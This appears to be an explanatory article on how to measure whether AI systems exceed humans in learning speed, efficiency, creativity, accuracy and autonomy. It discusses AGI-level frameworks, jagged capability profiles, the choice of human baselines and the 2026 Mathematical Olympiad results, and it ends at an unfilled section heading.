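# Measuring Whether Machines Exceed Humans in Learning Speed, Efficiency, Creativity, Accuracy and Autonomy

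## What it means for a machine to exceed humans

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long compared machines with people by giving both the same tasks and scoring the results. Forecasters often expect machines to surpass people in several ways at once, by learning faster, costing less, inventing more, making fewer errors and needing less supervision. These are five separate claims, and a system can exceed humans in one respect while falling far short in the others.

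Public discussion tends to reduce learning speed, efficiency, creativity, accuracy and autonomy to a single word, "smarter". On November 2, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that AI was mostly not as smart as the smartest scientist at the start of the year, and "now it's mostly smarter than them" (The Express Tribune, *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says*, 2026). By the end of that month, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman wanted AI labs to agree on limits to how smart their systems get, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Setting such limits requires a way to measure "smarter", which is impossible until the speaker specifies on which tasks, than which people, and at what cost.

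### On what, than whom, at what cost

A pocket calculator does long division better than any person but can do almost nothing else. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) shows this kind of imbalance by placing systems on a grid. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine at least as capable as a person at most tasks.) The rows rank performance, meaning how well a system does compared with people who have the relevant skill, and the columns separate systems by generality, the breadth of tasks on which they do well. The calculator is in the "no AI" row. Two chess systems are in the narrow column at higher levels of performance: Deep Blue, which defeated the world champion in 1997, is level with the top 1 percent of skilled adults, and the modern program Stockfish is above all humans.

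A language-model agent of 2026 exceeds people differently. A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, and an agent is a language model that uses software tools to work through a task step by step. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among the year's examples the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Competent programmers could do that job eventually, so the agent's advantage there is mainly speed. The same agent would probably lose to Stockfish at chess unless it could use Stockfish as a tool.

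Whether a machine exceeds humans depends on which humans it is compared with. *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools. It also points out that human competence is itself fitted to a narrow range of tasks. The argument seems right about the phrase on its own. Testers can supply a reference point by naming a comparison group, but they name very different ones. Morris and colleagues would judge English writing only against adults who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, prefer a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The median chemist is much harder to beat at chemistry than the median school graduate, so a machine could be above the human median by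 one standard but not by the other.

Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence at groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They limit the technology to that date because people with better tools perform better, and without a cutoff they could in principle match any machine by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the task. Altman's "smartest scientist" comparison uses one unnamed person and doesn't specify tools or time.

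The comparison also depends on the date, because computing costs fall. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. A machine may therefore outperform experts years before it is cheap enough to replace them.

### The five dimensions

A capability dimension is a way in which systems and people can be better or worse than one another. The five dimensions in the forecasters' claim have their everyday meanings, though other writers often use different words for them.

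| Dimension | Meaning | Small example | Words others use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning speed | How little experience a system needs to reach a given skill on a task new to it | One newcomer to a card game plays well after five hands, another after fifty | Adaptability |
| Efficiency | The time, money or energy spent to reach a given result | Two translators deliver equally good contracts, one in an hour and one in a day | Speed, cost |
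| Creativity | The production of things that are both new and valuable | A cook invents a dish that diners come back for | Originality |
| Accuracy | The share of outputs that are correct on a stated set of tasks | A clerk enters 98 of 100 invoices correctly | Precision |
| Autonomy | How much a system does without human direction | An assistant books a whole trip from one instruction, without asking about each hotel | Independence |

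"Speed" causes the most confusion, because people who call a machine fast usually mean that it finishes quickly, which is efficiency rather than learning speed. A system can answer in a second even if it needed far more practice than any person to learn how. Burnell and colleagues leave response speed off their list of mental faculties, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections. They still want testers to measure it everywhere, because a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

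"Precision" can also mislead. To a statistician it means that repeated measurements agree with each other, which is closer to reliability, or how consistently a system succeeds when it repeats the same task or does a similar one. The clerk's accuracy score would be the same whether the two errors fell on the same two customers every week or on different ones. Calibration is a separate property, which measures how closely a person's or machine's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A clerk who flags the two doubtful invoices is more useful than one who is sure of all hundred.

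Of all the dimensions, creativity has the definition that gives testers the least guidance. Burnell and colleagues accept the usual definition, novelty plus quality, but note that judgments of quality are subjective and vary by field, especially when the thing judged is entirely new.

Measures of autonomy must separate a machine's ability to work alone from its permission to do so. Morris and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy, from a person doing everything to an AI acting alone. In their account, greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but designers and users still choose the level. For example, a firm whose software could run its accounts unaided might still require a signature on every payment. Altman made a similar distinction in Abu Dhabi, where he accompanied his claim about scientists with a warning against handing decisions to AI.

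Unlike a person, software can be copied along with everything in its memory, which affects comparisons on all five measures. Genewein and colleagues count this lossless copying, and the sharing of experience between copies, among the basic advantages of digital systems. A machine that needs a hundred times more practice than a person might still have an advantage if ten thousand copies share what it learns. Whether that counts as faster learning depends on whether the tester compares one copy with one person or all the copies with a whole profession.

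### What a test result describes

Most evidence about AI comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A capability profile reports scores on several dimensions separately. Burnell and colleagues propose building one by giving a system a wide range of tasks it has not seen before, giving people the same tasks under the same conditions, and then calculating what percentage of the people the system outperforms in each of ten mental faculties. Their published profiles are of hypothetical systems, but *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for several real ones. Factual memory, language and social understanding were among the strongest abilities, while planning actions and keeping track of objects that are out of sight were among the weakest. The systems had similar strengths and weaknesses,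 and differed more in their overall level.

Such results depend on whether a test measures a model or a system. A model is a trained network. A system combines a model with a harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and instructions. Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system, since developers often do not disclose its parts and people never use the model alone. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that the same model then counts as more intelligent when someone improves its harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A harness can also invalidate a test, since a question about a historical event measures memory only if the system cannot look up the answer.

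*A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the term "capability contortions" for the use of strengths to cover for profound weaknesses, such as retrieving documents to make up for poor memory. Someone who only needs the work done can mostly ignore the contortion, but anyone predicting how the system will perform without the documents needs to account for it. At a minimum, Burnell and colleagues require that the people in the comparison get the same tools as the machine.

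Researchers also distinguish between a system's capability, which is what it can do, and its propensity, which is what it tends to do. Burnell and colleagues include under propensity how willing a system is to take risks and how well its behavior fits human values. A system might be able to forge an invoice but never do it, or be able to finish a long proof but habitually give up halfway. Benchmarks are mostly meant to measure capability, but they record behavior, so a failed task doesn't show whether the system lacked the skill or did not apply it. Sometimes a system performs below its capability because of how people use it. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert", at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults, but thought it might reach only "Competent", the 50th percentile, in practice because most people could not write instructions that brought out its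 best work.

### Why AI profiles are called jagged

The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. AI help substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar, a pattern the researchers called a "jagged technological frontier". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) stresses that failures can be so local that a small change in the wording or format of a request turns a good answer into a bad one. A high average is therefore little help to a user who cannot tell in advance where the AI will fail.

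People also have uneven abilities; a fine surgeon, for example, may be a bad driver. Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, therefore call a model jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from the typical human pattern. They subtract the human average from the model's score on a task, then divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how far people typically fall from that average. The resulting z-score puts different tasks on one scale.

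The paper's worked example uses two of Google's models. On a 15-question mathematics contest for strong American students, the human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is 1.99 standard deviations above that average. On a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2 percent with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41 percent, which is 1.02 standard deviations below average. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 0.47 above it on the puzzles. The paper's "jaggedness index", which is based on the spread between the two z-scores, fell from 1.50 to 0.91, so by this measure the newer model's performance is more even across the two tests.

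The paper offers these numbers to illustrate a method, and they support little beyond that. The mathematics score compares the model with contest entrants, while the puzzle score compares it with people who were not selected for skill. Both tests also limit how high a model can score. The maximum z-score is 2.50 on the contest and 1.57 on the puzzles, so a model that answered every question correctly would still get an index of about 0.47. Some of the apparent smoothing may have occurred only because the mathematics test had few questions left that the newer model could not answer.

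### The general factor in people

Human abilities are also uneven, but they are correlated, a pattern psychologists have relied on for over a century. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores move together. At 0, a person's score on one test doesn't help predict their score on the other, while at 1, either score exactly determines the other. At 0.5, someone who scores two standard deviations above average on a vocabulary test is likely to score about one above average on a puzzle test.

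In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that children's results in different school subjects all correlated positively. The correlation was 0.83 between classics and French, and 0.51 between mathematics and music. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes John Carroll's later reanalysis of more than 400 studies, all of which showed positive correlations among their tests. A single statistical component, which psychologists call the general factor or *g*, accounted for around 40 percent of the differences between people. Another review, *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, gives a range of 40 to 60 percent.

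This is why we can learn something about a person from one number. Two different batteries of tests rank people in nearly the same order of *g*, and the ranking also helps predict outcomes that the tests didn't measure. Deary and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.8 between intelligence scores at about age 11 and national examination results at 16, and moderate correlations with performance at work. People who score 15 IQ points higher in youth have a 20 to 25 percent lower risk of various illnesses and of death over the following decades. However, more than half of the differences in test scores usually come from narrower abilities, the particular test and luck on the day, rather than from *g*.

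Nobody knows what causes the general factor, *g*. It may reflect a real general ability that drives performance on every test. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* says a rival "sampling" account is not easily dismissed. On that account, any two tests draw on some of the same basic mental processes, and this overlap alone produces the correlations. Under either account, *g* summarizes differences among people. An employer can infer a little about how well an applicant reads from a high arithmetic score, because people who do well at one tend to do well at the other, but can't make the same inference from a calculator's perfect arithmetic.

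Whether the scores of AI systems rise and fall together as people's do is a separate question. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without reference to the literature on human testing. A tester who cannot assume that one score stands in for the rest has to choose the dimensions, define them tightly enough to measure, and decide which people to compare the system with and under what conditions. Learning speed, efficiency, creativity, accuracy and autonomy each need their own measures. Testers need those results before they can decide whether to combine them into one judgment, and how far a strength in one dimension may make up for a weakness in another. Forecasts of when machines will lead on several dimensions build on that judgment. Whether such a lead would make a system hard to control depends on that judgment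 too, and also on what the system tends to do and what people permit it to do.

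## Choosing the dimensions

Whether a machine outperforms people can depend on what the evaluator chooses to score. For example, a program that reads X-rays may beat radiologists on accuracy and cost per scan, but the radiologists may need fewer examples to learn to recognize a new disease.

Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing dimensions by defining a single score over every possible task. Others borrow a list of abilities from human psychology or start from what a regulator would need to know about a system.

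### One score for every possible task

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, take intelligence to be an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula turns that ability into a number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions, such as a person or a program.
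- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game. At each step it takes in the agent's action and returns an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
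- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

If the shortest description of one game is 10 bits long and that of another is 20 bits, the first game has a weight of 1/1,024 and the second has a weight of 1/1,048,576. Doing well at the simpler game therefore counts 1,024 times as much.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. A sensible person continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The weights favor agents that guess the way this person does. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor. There is also a practical worry that the tasks people care about may not have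 short descriptions.

The formula distinguishes narrow from general skill. Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess has a small weight and the program can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that records how much reward each action has brought, picks the best one 90 percent of the time and otherwise acts at random. Agents that plan ahead also score higher. In one of their examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for 16 times the reward of resting. An agent that looks only one step ahead will stay at the bottom.

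Nobody can compute the score, because nobody can compute K. To show that a program is the shortest description of something, one has to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general procedure can identify them all in advance. Legg and Hutter suggest an approximation: generate random programs, test the agent in the environments they describe, and weight each result by the program's length.

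Even the approximation depends on which programming language the tester uses to measure length. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but each bit doubles or halves a weight, so a 20-bit difference could change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this can change how agents rank, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple languages.

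They call the measure "in no way anthropocentric", but as a result they can't say where humans fall on it. Because much of the brain is specialized for processing sensory input, they suspect people might not score so high compared with some learning algorithms.

A single score also hides most of what the forecasters' claim is about. While developing their formula, Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. The first agent leads 90 to 36 after 100 steps, but the explorer leads 936 to 900 after 1,000. The total alone doesn't show which agent learned quickly and which ended up more skilled. The formula also has no term for computing time, so an agent that computes for a century before each move can score as well as one that responds immediately.

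Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, now use the score only as an informal guide. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of current and future human interest. That seems reasonable, but somebody still has to choose the tasks.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects into a system that far outperforms any existing one across many general domains. The third form is quality superintelligence, which EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines as at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Bostrom compares the gap in quality between such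 a mind and a human one to the gap between humans and other animals.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, illustrates the idea with bakers. One baker can outdo another by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. The guide also shows why the three forms make awkward dimensions. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. For quality, "ten times" has no obvious meaning. The guide suggests that collective intelligence is mainly a way to work faster or better. If so, a tester using Bostrom's scheme is left with efficiency in time, which is easy to measure, and quality, which covers nearly everything else.

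Bostrom was interested in what such systems could eventually do. He argued that each form could be used to develop the others, so all three have the same "indirect reach" even though they start out good at different tasks. That may be right about the long run, but it doesn't help anyone score current systems.

### Performance, generality and autonomy

The "Levels of AGI" grid, which has rows for performance and columns for generality, is closer to a scoring scheme. Morris and colleagues call the lowest level of AI "Emerging", meaning equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Next come "Competent" and "Expert", followed by "Exceptional" (at the 99th percentile of skilled adults) and "Superhuman" (better than everyone). A general system gets the rating it reaches on most tasks, so a "Competent" system could still be superhuman at some of them.

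Percentiles make the comparison with people explicit, but they only give a rank. A runner at the 99th percentile might be a second or a minute faster than one at the 90th. The scale also stops at "Superhuman", where a system that barely beats the best person gets the same rating as one that beats them a thousandfold.

Generality is even harder to measure, because someone has to decide which tasks count and how many a system must pass. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100 percent, since people can't do everything either. They don't set an exact figure and want the set of tasks to keep growing.

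"Levels of AGI" puts its six levels of autonomy in a separate table, which starts with no AI and then has AI acting as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and finally agent. Autonomy is separate because the paper rates a system's potential throughout, rather than its deployment. For example, even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, an examiner will still want a learner to take the test in a car that doesn't drive itself.

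### Lists taken from human psychology

Psychologists have spent a century classifying human abilities, and AI researchers have borrowed the results. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the three levels of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, with the general factor *g* at the top, broad abilities such as memory and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all major IQ tests use this approach.

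*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and others, tests whether an AI matches a well-educated adult in ten domains taken from the theory. Three cover learned knowledge and skills (general knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing), and three cover memory (working memory, and the storage and retrieval of long-term memories). The other four are visual processing, auditory processing, speed and on-the-spot reasoning. Each domain contains narrower abilities that a tester can check with particular tasks. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, includes working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on earlier attempts. Each domain contributes a tenth of the total score.

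According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version of the human theory lists 16 broad abilities, and the ten domains leave out six physical or sensory ones. The full list includes smell, touch and control of movement. *A Definition of AGI*, which McGrew co-authored, omits physical abilities because it aims to measure the mind rather than the quality of sensors and limbs.

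Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, draws on psychology and neuroscience more widely and arrives at a different ten. Eight are basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

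The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

The lists overlap a good deal, but their differences would change a system's profile. Memory takes up three of the ten domains in *A Definition of AGI* but only one of DeepMind's faculties. Burnell and colleagues don't divide memory into short-term and long-term because that division describes the human brain and may not apply to a machine. *A Definition of AGI* also includes speed as a domain, while DeepMind's list leaves it out.

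DeepMind's framework leaves out response speed and creativity, both of which are among the forecasters' five claims. It omits response speed because speed depends on hardware, although Burnell and colleagues accept that it is partly cognitive, since a better strategy solves a problem sooner. They leave out creativity because quality is hard to judge and because novelty and quality may simply be general features of intelligent behavior. They would instead test some of its ingredients, such as the ability to produce many distinct ideas. A full account of propensities, such as willingness to take risks, was beyond the scope of a framework about capabilities, though they consider one critical for decisions about deployment.

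*A Definition of AGI* also splits creativity across categories, placing the rapid production of ideas under memory retrieval. Neither list has a separate category for autonomy. Both cover learning, but a tester could score "learning" or "memory storage" by checking that a system acquired something, without measuring how much practice it needed. François Chollet's 2019 measure accounts for practice by treating intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

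Human tests may also measure something different in machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a standardized test battery guarantees a repeatable procedure, but doesn't by itself establish construct validity or measurement invariance for AI. Construct validity means that the test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Measurement invariance means that the same score indicates the same thing in humans and machines. A person who repeats ten digits backward has to hold them in mind, whereas a language model may still have them in its input. Both could score ten out of ten, but the score would reflect a limit of memory only in the person.

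Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet shown how a weakness in each faculty affects performance in real work. For now, these lists seem most useful for diagnosing why a system fails.

### Properties of agents

A regulator may care more about what a system can do to the world than about how its mental abilities are categorized. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) therefore describes agents by four properties, each graded from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control, and efficacy is the ability to perceive and affect an environment. Goal complexity covers how many subgoals an agent can plan and balance, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle.

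The unusual dimension is efficacy, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade by combining how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. An agent with limited powers in the physical world gets a 3, the same as one with moderate powers that must act through human intermediaries. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, gets only a 1 because it can't affect anything beyond the game.

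A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and 2 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, scores 4 for goal complexity and 3 for the other dimensions when it has software tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that these scores change with the tools and the setting. For example, a financial model that recommends trades has much less efficacy than the same model with permission to execute them.

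Unlike the forecasters' questions, these grades don't measure whether an agent does its job better than a person. AlphaGo's grades are low even though it played Go at a level few people could match. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence also concerns control more than comparison with humans.

### Four tests for a usable dimension

None of these schemes matches the five claims about learning speed, efficiency, creativity, accuracy and autonomy. That isn't a reason to drop the five, since they describe what employers and forecasters actually want to know. But a tester needs to check that each can carry a measurement. Four tests seem sufficient:

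- **It has a unit.** The tester can state how large a difference is, as well as which side is ahead.
- **It can vary while the others stay fixed.** Two systems can differ on this dimension and be equal on the rest. The dimensions may still be correlated, as human abilities are.
- **It belongs to the system rather than to its deployment.** The score doesn't change when an owner moves the same system to another office or gives it different permissions.
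- **People can be scored on it.** Without a human score there is nothing to exceed.

| Dimension | Has a unit? | Varies separately? | Belongs to the system? | Can people be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning speed | Yes: examples or attempts needed to reach a stated skill | Yes, if the tester counts experience and not hours | Mostly, though a harness with memory can improve it | Yes, but a person's earlier experience is hard to count |
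| Efficiency | Yes: seconds, dollars or joules per result | Yes, for results of equal quality | Partly: hardware and prices affect it | Yes, from hours, wages and energy use |
| Creativity | No natural one: mostly judges' ratings | Partly: in some fields an idea has to be correct to be valuable | Partly: novelty depends on what already exists | Yes, by the same judges |
| Accuracy | Yes: percentage correct | Yes | Yes, with a fixed harness | Yes, on the same tasks |
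| Autonomy | Partly: length of work done without help, or graded levels | Partly: frequent errors limit how long a system can work alone | The ability does, the permission doesn't | Yes: employees also differ in how much supervision they need |

Accuracy does best and creativity worst, but it matters more that the five are different kinds of quantity. Learning speed is the ratio of a result to the experience used to reach it, and efficiency is the ratio of a result to the time, money or energy used. A tester therefore has to set the required result before measuring either one, because a program that answers for a tenth of a cent is not efficient if its answers are wrong.

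With ratios, "ten times better" has a definite meaning, which may be why people who build mathematical models of AI progress like them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that recent models of AI systems improving AI often track computational efficiency, which avoids the "extremely thorny issues" of measuring intelligence. But Ord adds that these models describe an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion.

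Creativity and accuracy describe the output. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, which makes multiples hard to interpret. A system that improves from 90 to 99 percent gives only 10 percent more correct answers but makes 90 percent fewer errors. Creativity has no upper limit and no agreed scale.

Autonomy depends partly on what a system's overseers permit, so a tester should score only the system's ability to work alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring goal complexity by comparing the tasks an agent completes with the effort people need for them, which could provide a unit for this score.

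The tests also rule out some attractive candidates. Efficacy fails the third test because it depends heavily on tools and surroundings. Generality passes that test but has no unit until someone specifies a list of tasks, so it is better used to describe how widely a lead on the other dimensions holds.

### Abilities that only machines have

One objection to requiring that people can be scored is that the list may miss abilities that only machines have, and so understate how far ahead machines are. Burnell and colleagues concede that AI systems already have abilities outside the human range, such as perceiving distance with lasers and generating images directly. Language models also take in text without seeing or hearing it. Morris and colleagues imagine a superintelligence that decodes thoughts from brain signals or talks with animals.

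The objection is a good one against lists of mental faculties, but it has less force against dimensions that score results, because many of these abilities are new means to an end that people also pursue. For example, a laser sensor helps a car locate a pedestrian in the dark, and a tester can compare how often the car and a human driver get the position right. Burnell and colleagues treat text similarly, requiring a system to understand a passage at least as well as a person who reads it. Genewein and colleagues note that a language model can take in several books in seconds, which is a large advantage in efficiency.

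Comparing a machine with humans adds little when no person can do the task at all. Morris and colleagues reason that a system with such a skill outperforms all humans by definition, but the same is true of a metal detector. Reporting what the system achieves, in whatever unit suits the task, is more informative than calling it superhuman.

The objection does hold for properties that aren't skills. Genewein and colleagues point out that people can back up an AI system, restore it, pause it indefinitely and move it to a better computer. An ordinary test of one system won't detect these properties, because a single copy of a model can give the same answers as a million copies. An evaluator should therefore record separately how many copies can run, how quickly they can start and whether they share what they learn, even though there are no human figures for comparison.

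## Setting the human baseline

To show that a machine exceeds people, a tester needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The tester has to choose the people, the conditions and the scale of comparison, and any of these choices can change whether the machine exceeds the baseline.

### Which people

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 competition on questions from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. About forty strong undergraduates and subject specialists, in eight teams, had four and a half hours to answer 23 questions. The average team solved 19 percent, slightly less than the 22 percent solved by OpenAI's o4-mini model. Together, the teams solved 35 percent, counting every question that at least one team got right.

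The model is long out of date, but choosing between the two human figures is still difficult. No team had specialists in all four of the advanced fields tested, so 19 percent probably understates what a well-chosen team could do. The 35 percent figure overstates human performance relative to the model's, because it counts up to eight human attempts at each question but only one by the model. Epoch AI put the fair figure for the competition at around 20 to 30 percent, a range that includes the model's score.

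The right human baseline depends on what the comparison is for. The average adult is a sensible baseline for everyday help, such as filling in a tax form, but a firm that wants to automate accounting should compare the machine with trained accountants. Calling a machine "superhuman" implies a comparison with the best individual, and a claim that it can replace a research institute should be tested against a team with the institute's skills.

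An employer who wants to remove people from a job entirely should also test a person using the AI. A program could beat every unaided bookkeeper and still do worse than a bookkeeper who uses it and catches its mistakes. The FrontierMath competition can't show whether AI outperforms people who use it, because the rules allowed internet searches but not generative AI.

### Under what conditions

Test conditions can change whether a model beats humans, even when the people and questions stay the same. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 AI models and 153 people on questions about images. In one condition, people saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question. In another, they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. On two-option questions, online participants got 66.9 percent right in the first condition and 81.0 percent in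 the second. Thirteen of the 20 models beat the first score, but only six beat the second.

Most of the improvement came from viewing time. Reading the question first added 5.2 percentage points when people could look for as long as they wanted, but only 1.8 when they got a glimpse. Kang and colleagues recommend unlimited viewing with the question first as the standard baseline, because it best matches how testers evaluate models. That seems right for a general comparison, although the glimpse condition is closer to the situation of a driver who has to recognize a hazard at once.

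Pay matters too, since people who earn the same fee for careless answers have little reason to try hard. The FrontierMath organizers offered $1,000 to the winning team and $150 to participants who won nothing. Time limits are harder to make fair. The model took about 5 to 20 minutes per problem, whereas participants who answered a survey spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favorite problem. Epoch AI thought people might have done substantially better with more time.

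### On what scale

Testers commonly report a percentile, a ratio or a win rate, and these can lead to different conclusions from the same scores. If five people score 10, 60, 60, 60 and 60 on a test and a machine scores 55, the machine beats the human average of 50 but outscores only one of the five people.

A win rate is the share of direct comparisons that one side wins. If a machine beats a person by one point on 90 tasks and loses by 50 points on 10 others, its win rate is 90 percent, but its average score is 4.1 points lower than the person's. The win rate is the better measure when only winning matters, as in a chess match. In surgery or flying, the ten large losses would matter more than the 90 small wins.

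The ratio between two scores depends on the baseline they are measured from. In the image experiment, 81.0 percent is about 1.2 times 66.9 percent when both are measured from zero. Measured from 50 percent, the score expected from guessing on two-option questions, the higher score is about 1.8 times the lower.

### DeepMind's three-stage protocol

Google DeepMind's protocol for building capability profiles, by Burnell and colleagues, settles most of these choices in advance. In the first stage, the AI system does tasks for each of the ten mental faculties. The tasks should be "held out", meaning they stay private so that developers can't train a system on them. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. The tasks for each faculty should come in several formats and levels of difficulty, including some that are easy for people but hard for machines.

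In the second stage, a large representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools.

In the third stage, testers convert the system's results into percentiles of the human sample and report how uncertain each percentile is. The percentiles are uncertain because the tasks may be poorly written or too alike, or may not isolate the intended faculty, and because the system may give different answers when it repeats a task.

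The protocol suits questions about typical educated adults, but it is much less informative about experts. A system at the 99th percentile still scores below about one person in a hundred, which is many people worldwide. The sample may also miss the relevant experts. If one adult in 10,000 has a rare skill, a random sample of 1,000 adults has about a 90 percent chance of including nobody who has it. The system could then outperform everyone in the sample without being compared with an expert.

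Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability. They consider requiring a system to match the best score in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify, and one more exceptional participant could raise that score a lot. Testers who want to make claims about experts need to recruit experts separately.

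### The 2026 Mathematical Olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, students under 20 try to solve six problems worth seven points each. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their AI systems had answered everything correctly, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, as NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reported. The verdict depends on which people the systems are compared with:

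- **The average adult.** The systems are far ahead. Most adults would probably score close to zero on problems that are hard even for national teams.
- **The average contestant.** The systems are again well ahead. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) ranks a score of 18 in 263rd place, so the middle contestant scored 18 or less out of 42.
- **The best contestants.** The result is a tie. The systems outscored 659 contestants and equaled the other seven, and since nobody can score more than 42, the test can't show which of them is better.

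A year earlier, in 2025, Google's system earned 35 points, while five students earned full marks, as Dawn reported. Headlines about "gold-medal" performance obscure this difference, because the gold-medal cutoff is well below a perfect score. In 2026 it was 29 points, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

Students and machines also worked under different conditions. Students work alone with pen and paper for four and a half hours on each of two days. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit answers by a deadline (InternetUA, *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі*, 2026). Xiaohongshu said the rules strictly prohibited human intervention and that the organizers received its system's solutions for grading.

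A ban on human help doesn't limit how many solutions a system can try. In objecting to the 2025 results, Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* compared a model that generates several solutions and submits the best to several students who work separately and hand in only their best answer. That year the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organizers could not validate how much computing the companies had used or whether people had helped, according to The Sizzle. The objection matters for a claim that one machine reasons better than one student, but much less to someone who just wants the problems solved and can afford the extra attempts.

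A tie with the best students does not show how a model compares with professional mathematicians. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, Castelvecchi (2026) reported that in June 2026 the top model scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of previously unseen problems, and fell short of top mathematicians. This result applies only to the models tested then.

### Debate champions and canvassers

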